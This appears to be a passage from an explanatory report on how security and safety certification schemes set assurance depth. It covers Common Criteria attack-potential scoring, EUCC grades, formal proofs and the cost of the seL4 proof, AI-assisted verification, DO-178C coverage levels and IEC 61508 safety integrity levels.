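| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers both finding the weakness and exploiting it. Knowledge of the product is rated restricted if the developer shares it only under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity is rated easy if the attacker needs less than a day's access and fewer than ten samples of the product. If the attacker can never get enough access, the attack counts as infeasible regardless of the other factors.

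Suppose an expert spends most of a month discovering that the card's memory driver queues its writes, with the help of a manual that the chip maker gives only to customers who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The expert then steals a card, connects it to an ordinary reader and cuts the power after each wrong guess, before the deduction becomes permanent. At five seconds a guess, all 10,000 PINs take about 14 hours. The score is

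4 (one month) + 6 (expert) + 3 (restricted) + 1 (easy) + 0 (standard) = 14.

The total decides which levels the product can still pass.

| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | EAL1 to EAL4 |
| 20–24 | High | EAL1 to EAL5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | EAL1 to EAL7 |

The attack scores 14 points, so it requires Moderate attack potential. An EAL4 product has to withstand only Enhanced-Basic attackers, so the card can pass at EAL4 with the flaw still in it, as a residual vulnerability. The card fails at EAL5, EAL6 and EAL7. In Sweden, evaluators need to report only residual vulnerabilities that are one band above the assumed attacker. In an EAL4 evaluation they would report this flaw, but not one that scores 20, which is two bands above.

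The result depends on the evaluator's judgement. If the evaluator thinks two weeks would have been enough, the total drops to 12 and the card fails at EAL4 as well. The handbook acknowledges that the values are "not mathematically proven" and lets certification bodies adjust them for particular technologies. Its own example gives the attack on the terminal 1 point, although days of work and easy access total 2 in its table. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026) repeats an earlier criticism that the method is too generic and subjective. The three work for Italy's cybersecurity agency, which also certifies products. They add that the score doesn't account for how much damage an attack does, so a damaging flaw and a trivial one are equally acceptable once they are hard enough to exploit.

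Smart card laboratories use a refined version of attack-potential scoring, described in ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025). They score an attack once for the person who discovers it and once for someone who repeats it from a script, then add the two scores. This shows whether an attack stays difficult after it is published. The guidance also lets certification bodies set a date after which the work of inventing a new type of attack no longer adds points to the score. Testing a new chip against attackers with High attack potential should take about three person-months, so evaluators often have to extrapolate how long an attack would take instead of completing it.

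The smart card method has spread to products it suits less well. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, O'Donoghue (2026) lists its problems on behalf of an industry group of attack specialists. The method concentrates on physical attacks and on keys shared by many cards, but remote attacks that scale are a greater threat to owners of phones and other connected devices. The method is also poorly suited to attacks in several steps. His example is an attack on the part of a Qualcomm phone chip that isolates secrets from the main operating system. The attack combined four vulnerabilities, each worth only 6 to 8 points for discovery, to take control of the isolated part's kernel. The general handbook warns that several flaws together may deserve a lower rating than each alone, but it gives no rule for combining their scores.

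### How schemes choose a level

The Orange Book's publishers did not score attacks. Guidance that the Computer Security Center issued in 1985 told military buyers to compute a risk index from two facts they already had:

risk index = sensitivity of the most sensitive data − clearance of the least-cleared user.

On the data scale, Confidential was 2, Secret 3 and Top Secret 5. On the user scale, no clearance was 0, a Confidential clearance 2 and a Secret clearance 3. An index of 1 called for a B1 system, 2 for B2, 3 for B3 and 4 for A1. The guidance was somewhat more lenient at the upper end if the application programmers had adequate clearances.

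For example, a headquarters computer with Top Secret files, whose users all hold at least a Secret clearance, has an index of 5 − 3 = 2, so the headquarters needs a B2 system. If it gives an account to one clerk with a Confidential clearance, the index rises to 3 and it needs a B3 system. With an uncleared user the index is 5, which according to the guidance was beyond the technology of the time unless the programmers were cleared.

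Two buyers with the same facts would get the same answer from the index, which isn't guaranteed with attack scores. But the index measures only the danger that users will read data above their clearance. It doesn't help with a signature card, because the likely attacker is a thief with no account or clearance, and the card's owner worries about forgery as well as secrecy.

The Common Criteria's advice on when to use each level refers loosely to threats and the value of assets. EAL1 is for cases where the threats do not seem serious, EAL6 is for "protecting high value assets against significant risks", and EAL7 is for extremely high risks or assets valuable enough to justify the cost. The advice for the levels in between is almost circular. For example, EAL3 is for people who require a moderate level of assurance, and EAL5 is for those who require a high one.

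The handbook's more useful procedure runs the scoring in reverse. Whoever writes a protection profile or security target lists the attacks that must not succeed, scores each, and takes the highest score. If a government decides that its signature cards must withstand an expert who has a month to spend, the highest score is 14. The cards must then resist Moderate attackers, which requires at least AVA_VAN.4. Motivation earns no points in the table, but it also matters here, because someone is more likely to spend the month if the asset is valuable.

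AVA_VAN.4 belongs to EAL5, but the government need not ask for EAL5. According to ETSI, evaluators use the same kinds of evidence for AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5, and an EAL4 developer already supplies all of them. A developer can therefore claim EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5, and the evaluator will search as hard for attacks as at EAL7. The developer does not have to supply the semiformal descriptions, the well-structured code or the proofs. Whether leaving them out is worthwhile depends on how much they help an evaluator find flaws.

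The European Union's Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC, bases its two grades, "substantial" and "high", on the expected attacker alone. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), as it stood in January 2025, a certificate is "substantial" if it covers AVA_VAN.1 or 2 and "high" if it covers AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5. The product's label is required to show the grade and the AVA_VAN level, but not the EAL. The chosen AVA_VAN level also requires the design evidence it depends on.

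Unaugmented products at EAL1 to EAL3 are rated "substantial", and those at EAL4 and above are rated "high". The "high" grade is very broad. EU law describes it as protection against attackers "with significant skills and resources", yet a product at AVA_VAN.3 can receive it even if a single expert could break the product with a month, a manual and a card reader. Buyers who care about the difference have to read the AVA_VAN number on the label. The European Commission also restricts AVA_VAN.4 and 5 to technologies with an agreed evaluation method, such as smart cards, and to exceptional cases that a national authority approves. This probably makes scores more comparable between laboratories, but it excludes many ordinary software products from the upper levels.

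### When AI does the attacker's work

The scoring table is based on people finding and exploiting the flaws. Elapsed time and expertise can together contribute up to 27 points, and 25 are enough to put an attack beyond High. AI systems now find and exploit software flaws quickly, which reduces the time and expertise an attack needs. Suppose an AI agent directed by a merely proficient person needs a day to find the card's queueing flaw and break the PIN. The score falls from 14 to 0 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 7, and the unchanged card would then fail at every level.

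Certifiers have long known that scores fall over time. ETSI warned in December 2025 that a system expected to resist High attackers may in time resist only Basic ones, because people refine attacks and share them. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) quantifies this for cars, where engineers use a similar table. The first person to attack a component may need months to characterise it, but later attackers need only the published procedure and the same equipment. This can lower the time and expertise scores by up to 16 points, on a scale whose rating bands are 5 to 14 points wide. AI could have the same effect even if nobody publishes the attack.

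In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, cites a Google estimate that the mean time to exploit a newly disclosed vulnerability has fallen to minus seven days. This means attackers typically strike before a patch exists. The figure covers all attackers, so it does not show how much of the change is due to AI.

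Patches give attackers information. In the abstract of *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products* (2026), a talk at the standard's 2026 conference (ICCC, 2026), staff of Italy's cybersecurity agency say that attackers use AI to compare a program with its patched version and discover vulnerabilities within minutes. This is a problem for owners of certified products, who may have to choose between the patch and the certified version. A European certificate can run for five years, and the attack scores behind it may go badly out of date in that time.

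Certifiers could keep the table and update the scores. The handbook's rules for products built from certified components offer a precedent. Evaluators need not reopen a component's old public vulnerabilities unless the attack has clearly become much easier, for example through "some new technology". Under the EUCC, certificate holders are also expected to reassess each newly found vulnerability that applies to their product, including its attack potential. Malacario and colleagues consider this too slow by hand, given that researchers and vendors published about 40,700 vulnerabilities in 2024. They propose estimating attack potential automatically from the severity scores that accompany most published vulnerabilities. This would speed up the sorting, but severity scores do not record how long an attack takes or how much skill it needs, so the estimate could miss the factors that AI changes.

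Nobody has settled where AI belongs in the table. O'Donoghue lists "Agentic AI" as a new topic under the time factor but gives it no value. It could also count as equipment. An ordinary subscription would presumably be standard and add no points, while a large team of agents on rented hardware might be specialised and add 4 points, since the handbook puts hundreds of linked PCs in that class. The handbook already says that equipment can replace time or expertise and that evaluators should score the combination with the lowest total. If laboratories follow this strictly, they should check for every attack whether using a publicly available model would lower the total.

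Laboratories need to know which parts of an attack AI shortens. For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the resources a median-skilled colleague would need to repeat thirteen major historical attacks without AI. Reconnaissance and weaponisation (building the exploit) took the most. These estimates give a human baseline, and an evaluator could lower the score for each phase as models become proficient at it. *Graph of Effort* (2025) scores the attacker's use of AI directly, based on whether ready-made tools exist for each step and, if not, whether the attacker could find data to train a model. This method was more informative when attackers needed a specialised model for each task. General-purpose models can now do much of the work, so a ready-made tool will often exist.

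The Italian agency expects this kind of adjustment. The abstract of another of its talks, *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), argues that certification should evolve with AI rather than be replaced. ICCC's *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026) describes a related ISO project that will define attack potential for products containing neural networks. The project concerns attacks on AI, such as poisoned training data, and would not by itself correct the scores for attacks by AI.

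Updated scores could change the upper levels considerably. Suppose time and expertise eventually add no points. An attack on a smart card would still score points for the samples and laboratory equipment it requires. An attacker who can reach a network product over the internet has unlimited access and needs only a computer, so only secrecy about the design would still add points. It adds at most 11, which is Enhanced-Basic, and none if the source code is public. Any exploitable flaw in such a product would then rule out EAL4 and above. The product could pass at those levels only if evaluators found no exploitable flaw, whereas today they can accept one that is hard enough to use. The certificate would mean little unless they searched at least as thoroughly as an attacker with AI.

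## Formal models and proofs at the highest levels

EAL6 and EAL7 add proofs about the product, which require someone to describe it mathematically first. An evaluator who has attacked a product without success knows only that those attacks failed, while a proof can cover every possible sequence of commands, including those nobody thought to try.

### From policy to proof: a one-way link

Suppose a ministry wants to bring weather reports from a public network into a secret one, and nothing may travel back. It buys a link with a single block of memory. In LOAD mode only the public network can read and write the memory, and in DELIVER mode only the secret network can. The secret network needs write access because it marks the reports it has fetched.

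In ordinary language, the policy is that secret data never reaches the public network. To state this mathematically, the developer ignores almost everything about the link. A state of the model consists of the mode and a value called *secret*. This value is "yes" if the secret network has written to the memory since the link last erased it, and "no" otherwise. The link starts in LOAD mode with *secret* = no. A state is secure if

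mode = LOAD ⇒ *secret* = no.

The developer wants to prove that this formula is an invariant, which means that it holds in every state the link can reach. The link can take four actions:

| Action | Mode before | Mode after | Effect on *secret* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load: the public network reads or writes | LOAD | LOAD | None |
| Hand over: the link switches | LOAD | DELIVER | None |
| Use: the secret network reads or writes | DELIVER | DELIVER | May become yes |
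| Return: the link erases the memory and switches | DELIVER | LOAD | Becomes no |

The starting state is secure. Loading leaves the state unchanged. The actions of handing over and using both end in DELIVER mode, where the formula imposes no condition. Returning ends in LOAD mode, but with *secret* = no. Each action therefore takes a secure state to a secure state, and by induction no sequence of actions can reach an insecure one.

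Common Criteria (2012) let the developer choose which policies to model. ISO/IEC (2022) requires the model to cover every functional requirement, and the proven properties to cover every security objective, which is the security target's term for what the product should achieve against the threats. The developer must also explain how to reproduce the proofs, justify trust in the tools, and show that the underlying theory remains consistent, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

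### Matching the model to the product

The proof is about a four-row table, so the developer has to show that the product's specification corresponds to that table. The link's functional specification might give the public network the commands PUT and GET, which match the load action, and SEND, which matches handing over. It might give the secret network FETCH and MARK, which match use, and DONE, which matches return.

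Suppose the specification also lists a RESET button, which restarts the link in LOAD mode without erasing the memory. If someone presses it after the secret network has written to the memory, the link enters the insecure state. No action in the model does this, so the correspondence fails, although the proof is still correct for a link without a reset button.

At EAL6 the functional specification is semiformal, and the developer can argue the correspondence command by command. At EAL7 the developer must prove it. They first define when a state *t* of the specification matches a state *s* of the model. Here the modes must be the same, and *secret* must correctly record whether the secret network has written since the last erasure. The specification may track thousands of bytes where the model has one value. For every command that changes the state, the developer then proves:

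If *t* matches *s* and the command takes *t* to *t*′, then the model has an action that takes *s* to a state *s*′ matching *t*′.

The model therefore allows every behavior of the specified link, so the invariant also holds for the specification. A proof of this for RESET would fail because there is no suitable *s*′.

The proof that EAL7 requires for the subsystems works the same way, one level down. On DONE, the link's controller might signal the memory to erase itself and then change the mode. If the controller doesn't wait for the erasure to finish, the public network could read the remaining data. The subsystems would then violate the specification, and the proof would fail.

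### Where the proofs stop

EAL7 requires a mapping from the design to the code, not a proof about the code. The mapping must "demonstrate their correspondence", but ISO/IEC use the same phrase at EAL4 for a sample of the code. They reserve "formal proof" and "proof of correspondence" for the steps above the design-to-code mapping.

| What the developer must show | EAL6 | EAL7 |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the required properties | Proof | Proof |
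| The functional specification matches the model | Semiformal demonstration | Proof |
| The subsystems match the functional specification | Mapping | Proof |
| The modules match the subsystems | Mapping | Mapping |
| The source code matches the design | Mapping | Mapping |

Heiser (2023), in *Verification and seL4*, a set of lecture slides, likewise lists the treatment of the implementation as informal even at EAL7. Suppose a programmer writes the link's erasing routine like this:

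```
for (i = 0; i < SIZE - 1; i++) memory[i] = 0;
```

The loop stops one byte early, so the public network may be able to read a byte of secret data after each return. All the proofs remain valid, so EAL7 evaluators would have to find the mistake by reading or testing. They may well notice it, since tests at that level extend to the source code.

### Which products reach EAL6 and EAL7

Security chips and Java Card platforms, which let several small applications share one card, have accounted for almost all certificates at EAL6 and EAL7 in the past 20 years. The Joint Interpretation Library (2024), a group of European certification bodies, reports this in *ADV_SPM.1 interpretation for CC:2022 transition*. Data diodes, one-way links that usually send light through a fibre with no return path, have also reached these levels, and the Dutch company Fox-IT has had one certified at EAL7+. Separation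 kernels, which divide a computer into isolated partitions, have their own American protection profile for EAL6 and EAL7. Green Hills Software's INTEGRITY-178B reached EAL6+ in 2008. Among general-purpose operating systems, Heiser lists Mac OS X 10.6 at EAL3 and Windows 2000 at EAL4.

Products at the highest levels are small or do little because the developer has to prove that each new feature preserves all the existing invariants, and that the existing features preserve any new ones. This is manageable for a link with four actions, but a desktop operating system has hundreds of commands that act on shared data.

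Even a smart card can be too complex to model completely. The European certification bodies therefore allow partial models for a transitional period, and ENISA's *Formal methods* (2025) extends this to the EU scheme because of the effort full models take. A chip's developer must model at least its memory management and code loader, if it has them. For a Java Card platform, the minimum is the firewall between applications. The certificate must identify the modelled parts and their assurance level separately. Neither minimum includes a signature card's lockout rule, so the rule may remain unmodelled even if the card's platform has a formal model.

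### What the seL4 proof cost

The best public evidence on the cost of proof comes from a research project. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that its C code behaves as its specification requires, which is further than EAL7 goes. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the effort behind this proof and later ones:

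| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Formal specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof that the code matches the specification | 11 |
| Proofs of integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proof that the compiled program matches the code | 2 |

The team's *Proof Statistics* page lists the kernel at 8,700 lines of C, of which the 2009 proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of code it covered. By 2015, new features and further proofs had brought the total to around 500,000 lines of proof.

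Klein and colleagues calculate that the seL4 kernel and its first proof cost $362 per line of code. They expect that a team repeating the work on a new kernel with the same tools would spend $127 per line. For comparison, they cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, or $8.7 million for seL4. One of their earlier papers gave the rule as $10,000 per line, which they call an "embarrassing typo".

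The comparison suggests that proof need not cost more than conventional high-assurance work, but the two figures cover different things. The rule of thumb is for an industrial certification, while the seL4 figure excludes laboratory fees and the evidence that EAL6 requires on matters such as delivery and site security. The team also gives no data to support the rule and had an interest in a favourable result.

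Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification found another 144. Many were simple slips. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when no interrupt is active. The code handled this correctly almost everywhere, but in one place it checked for zero instead. Earlier, proving that the detailed design matched the top-level specification had led to about 500 changes in the two documents, about half of them related to bugs.

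The effort needed to verify later changes to the kernel varies widely. One new command, which combined a few existing ones, took a day to design and write and about a week to verify. Interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to add and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. A company that updates its product every month could hardly make many changes of the second kind.

### What a proof leaves open

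According to Klein and colleagues, a security proof can fail its users in three ways: the logic may be wrong, the assumptions may be unrealistic, or the proven property may not mean what people thought. They consider faulty logic a non-issue for seL4 because the program Isabelle/HOL checks every step of the proof against a small set of logical rules.

Errors in the specification are harder to exclude, because code that perfectly matches a bad specification is still bad. The seL4 team addressed this by proving security properties of the specification itself, which then carry over to the code. Proving integrity this way took about seven person-months, which they estimate is a tenth of what it would have taken on the code directly. The confidentiality proof exposed channels for leaking information that at first surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. Someone still has to judge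 whether the formal definition of confidentiality is the one the buyer needs, but that definition is much shorter than the code.

A definition can also be correct in what it covers but omit something an attacker can use. In the one-way link, the secret network decides when to send DONE, and the public network can see when the link returns to LOAD mode. A spy program on the secret network could leak a secret file one bit per delivery by waiting one second before sending DONE to signal a 0 and two seconds to signal a 1. The invariant would still hold, because the model does not include time. A data diode with no return path would prevent this leak.

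seL4's confidentiality proof has the same gap. None of its models mention time, and they say little about caches, whose contents can affect how fast a program runs. Klein and colleagues acknowledge this. They reply that the proof rules out whole classes of attack, and that its explicit assumptions show reviewers where to look for the rest. This is a good defence of the proof as evidence, but buyers who expect attackers to measure time need other protection too. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, was still presenting work on "time protection" for the kernel in July 2026.

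The proof also assumes that the hardware works as described and that whoever builds a product on seL4 configures it correctly. Devices must not access memory directly, because they could bypass the kernel. For the confidentiality proof, nearly all interrupts must be off, so device drivers have to poll their devices repeatedly for new events. Such restrictions are common for separation kernels, but the guarantee does not hold for a product that violates them.

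The compiler was another gap, since a faulty one can turn correct code into an incorrect program. The team closed this gap for seL4 by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. They found no compiler flaws in the process, although they had worked around some before. They found small mismatches between the compiler's interpretation of C and their own, but none led to incorrect behaviour.

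### Proofs written by AI

People wrote seL4's proofs by hand, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) gives the cost of this work as the reason verified software is still rare. AI systems now do much of it. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (February 2026) reported that a small language model had proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the seL4 project, compared with 27.06% for earlier attempts. Specialised systems may not be necessary, since *Harnessing Code Agents* reported that general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex did better than purpose-built proof systems.

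AI can also write long proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) describes how researchers guided Claude Code through a proof that a compiler preserves the meaning of terminating programs, without writing any of the proof themselves. The proof came to about 6,000 lines and took about 96 hours. At the average pace of the first seL4 proof, 6,000 lines would have taken one person about seven months. The comparison is crude because the seL4 team also had to develop its tools and Claude Code had a template to work from, but the difference is large.

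Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used AI to verify cryptographic code in production use. Their software translates the code into the language of Lean, a proof checker, and two AI systems then prove that the translated code meets a mathematical specification. Lean checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI cannot make a false theorem pass. In a Common Criteria evaluation, the developer would presumably have to justify trust in Lean and the translation, but not in the AI.

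*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that using AI to prove the 70,000 to 140,000 statements in seL4's proofs and their revisions would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at $12.60 each. The paper presents this as prohibitively high and proposes ways to reduce it. But by 2014 the seL4 team had spent about 29 person-years on proofs, specifications and tools, or about $4 million at the rate implied by the team's figures. The AI estimate assumes that each statement would cost the same as the average on other benchmarks, and it leaves out the cost of the people who decide what to prove.

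Evaluators' work matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports that Claude took no shortcuts in its proofs, but that a mistake in the definitions they relied on weakened one theorem. Succinct recommends writing such definitions by hand and using AI only for the proofs.

This could easily go wrong with the one-way link. Suppose someone defines *secret* as "the secret network has written to the memory since the link last changed mode", instead of "since the link last erased it". The secret network cannot write in LOAD mode, so *secret* is always "no" there, and the invariant holds even for a link that never erases anything. An AI could prove this in seconds, and the checker would accept the proof. To notice the problem, an evaluator would have to read the definition and understand what the ministry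 wanted.

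## Safety standards that tie depth of analysis to the severity of failure

Safety engineers also grade how closely someone must examine a design, but they base the grade on the harm a failure would cause. Smart card evaluators consider how capable an attacker the card must withstand, while aircraft engineers usually assume that nobody wants the software to fail and consider who would be hurt if it did. The more serious the consequences, the more evidence the developer must produce about the design and the code.

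The consequences of a failure are often easier to predict than what attackers will do, and engineers can assess them before writing any code. But safety standards also use acceptable failure rates, and for the worst failures these are so low that no practical test could confirm them. Engineers therefore rely on the quality of the development process, though it is disputed whether this justifies claiming such low rates.

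### Hazard classes in aviation

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by directing engine thrust forwards. In 1991, one opened while a Lauda Air Boeing 767 was climbing, and all 223 people on board died. Suppose a manufacturer is writing software that decides when the reversers of a new airliner may open.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list the ways each function could fail and judge the effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else. They have to consider unwanted actions as well as loss of function, and *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that unwanted actions are often more serious. For example, an aircraft needs more runway if its thrust reversers fail to open after landing, but it may crash if they open in flight. The software's grade depends on the worst failure it could cause, so the software that controls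 the reversers gets the highest grade.

| Failure condition | Typical effects | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
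| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, sets out the failure classes and their probabilities. A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", meaning engineers do not expect it during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. A hazardous failure may happen a few times in that period.

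The limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from a rough calculation. Past airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. They assumed, arbitrarily, that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

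The probability limits have not changed since the Concorde programme, and the FAA treats them as a supplement to engineering judgement. Normally, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

Severity also sets the depth of the safety analysis. For a minor failure, an appraisal of the design and installation is usually enough to show that the system cannot disturb other systems. A catastrophic failure normally requires a detailed analysis with estimated probabilities. Engineers might draw a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to the combinations of events that could cause it. The FAA accepts a less detailed analysis for simple, conventional equipment with a good service record, so the depth depends on novelty and complexity too.

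This analysis suits parts that wear out, because an engineer can estimate how often a valve sticks from the record of similar valves. Software, which does not wear out, fails when particular inputs trigger a mistake its developers made. Developers of simple systems could once find such mistakes by testing every case, but the FAA acknowledges that this is impossible or impractical for complex systems. It therefore accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for preventing and finding mistakes that is more rigorous when the possible failure is more severe.

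### What each software level requires

Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a standard that the American industry body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued as ED-12C. It consists mainly of objectives, which are results the developer must achieve, such as source code that complies with the design. The European regulator, EASA, states in its guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D*, that a developer who uses the standard should satisfy all the objectives for the assigned level.

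| Level | Objectives | Objectives with independence | Required coverage of the code by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision, modified condition/decision |
| B | 69 | 21 | Statement, decision |
| C | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

The counts are from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Sources agree on the total number of objectives, but other published tallies of those with independence are 30, 18, 5 and 2. These differ from Rapita's by three at every level, possibly because sources differ on whether to count the three objectives for liaison with the certification authority.

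Independence means that someone other than an item's author verifies it, according to the software company Ansys. That person can be a colleague, so the requirement is weaker than the Common Criteria's use of an outside laboratory. The certification authority or its delegates then review the developer's records. However, DO-178C developers must verify all of the code at level C and above, while an EAL4 evaluator checks only a sample of the code against the design.

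The largest increase in depth is between levels D and C. At level D the developer must test the software against its high-level requirements but can treat the code largely as a black box. At level C the developer must also produce and check a detailed design, review the source code against it, and measure how much of the code the tests run. Level A adds only two objectives to those of level B: the strictest kind of test coverage and verification of any compiled code that does not trace back to the source. Levels A and B otherwise differ only in who does the checking.

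A manufacturer can sometimes avoid level A by changing the design. If a separate lock would also keep the reversers shut in flight, the software may qualify for a lower level, provided the manufacturer can show that no single mistake could defeat both the lock and the software.

### Tracing requirements to code

DO-178C developers record which requirement each part of the design, code and tests comes from. For the reversers, part of the trail might be:

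- High-level requirement: The reversers shall open only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust.
- Low-level requirement: Open the reversers if the left or the right main wheels carry weight and the pilot has pulled the reverse lever.
- Code: `if ((left || right) && lever) open_reversers();`

A reviewer can follow the trail forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented, or backwards to find code that no requirement calls for, like the signature card's leftover factory command. Testers who work only from the requirements have no reason to run such code.

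Some code has a purpose that the high-level requirements do not mention. For example, wheels can bounce on landing, so a designer may decide that they must carry weight for a fifth of a second before the software registers a landing. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement. The developer must document it and report it to the safety engineers, who can judge whether the delay is dangerous. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, warn that if developers do not document derived requirements, there will probably be no tests for them, and the requirements will not reveal the gap.

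### Statement, decision and modified condition/decision coverage

Developers look for such gaps by measuring which parts of the code their tests have exercised. The three measures in DO-178C differ in how they treat decisions like the one in the reverser code, which has three conditions: the left wheels carry weight (A), the right wheels carry weight (B), and the pilot has pulled the lever (C). The reversers should open if (A or B) and C.

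Statement coverage requires tests to run every statement at least once. A single test with all three conditions true achieves this. Decision coverage also requires each decision to come out both true and false, so the developer could add a test with all three conditions false.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The table gives the results of six tests on the correct code and on three versions that each have a mistake.

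| Test | A | B | C | Correct code | Wheel check missing (C alone) | "And" instead of "or" | Exactly one of A and B, with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Open | Open | Open | Shut (wrong) |
| 2 | False | False | False | Shut | Shut | Shut | Shut |
| 3 | True | False | True | Open | Open | Shut (wrong) | Open |
| 4 | False | True | True | Open | Open | Shut (wrong) | Open |
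| 5 | False | False | True | Shut | Open (wrong) | Shut | Shut |
| 6 | True | False | False | Shut | Shut | Shut | Shut |

Tests 1 and 2 achieve statement and decision coverage, but the version with no wheel check passes both, even though it would open the reversers in flight whenever the pilot pulled the lever. Tests 3 to 6 achieve MC/DC, and test 5 exposes the missing wheel check. Tests 3 and 5 differ only in A and have different outcomes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 4 and 5 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 6 show it for C.

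MC/DC can still miss mistakes. In the last column, the programmer has written an "or" that excludes the case where both sets of wheels carry weight. This version would keep the reversers shut after every normal landing, yet it passes tests 3 to 6, and only test 1 catches it. A tester who started from the requirements would surely have included a normal landing. This helps explain why DO-178C treats coverage as a check on tests that developers have derived from the requirements. If the tests leave some code unexercised, the developer has to find out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

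Testing every combination of conditions would be safer, but a decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) can need as few as *n* + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in level A software from five airborne systems, two of which had 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, testing all combinations of 36 conditions would take almost 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need only 37 tests. About four-fifths of the expressions had a single condition, where MC/DC adds nothing to decision coverage. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey considered MC/DC difficult and exorbitantly expensive.

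No degree of coverage reveals a mistake in the requirement itself. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw with one main landing gear touching down well before the other. Its software allowed reverse thrust only once both carried weight, as the designers had specified, so it would have passed tests based on that specification. The resulting delay in reverse thrust contributed to the aircraft running off the end of the runway, and two people died.

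### Industrial equipment and cars

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as those that shut down chemical plants. *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (Ladkin, 2011) describes the standard's approach as measuring risk and reducing it until it is acceptable. This was new when the standard appeared in the late 1990s. The earlier ideal was to find everything that could go dangerously wrong and fix it.

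The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a band of acceptable failure rates. The band depends on whether the safety function acts occasionally or continuously.

| Level | Occasional use: probability of failure each time | Constant use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
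| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a chemical tank would overflow about once every ten years without protection, and its owner will tolerate one overflow in 20,000 years. An automatic cut-off may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it has to act, a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴, so it needs SIL 3.

IEC 61508 provides tables of software techniques for each SIL. It makes no recommendation about formal methods for specifying requirements at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. It also highly recommends MC/DC only at SIL 4. A developer may leave out a highly recommended technique but must justify the omission. This gives developers more freedom than DO-178C's objectives do, and more room to argue with the assessor.

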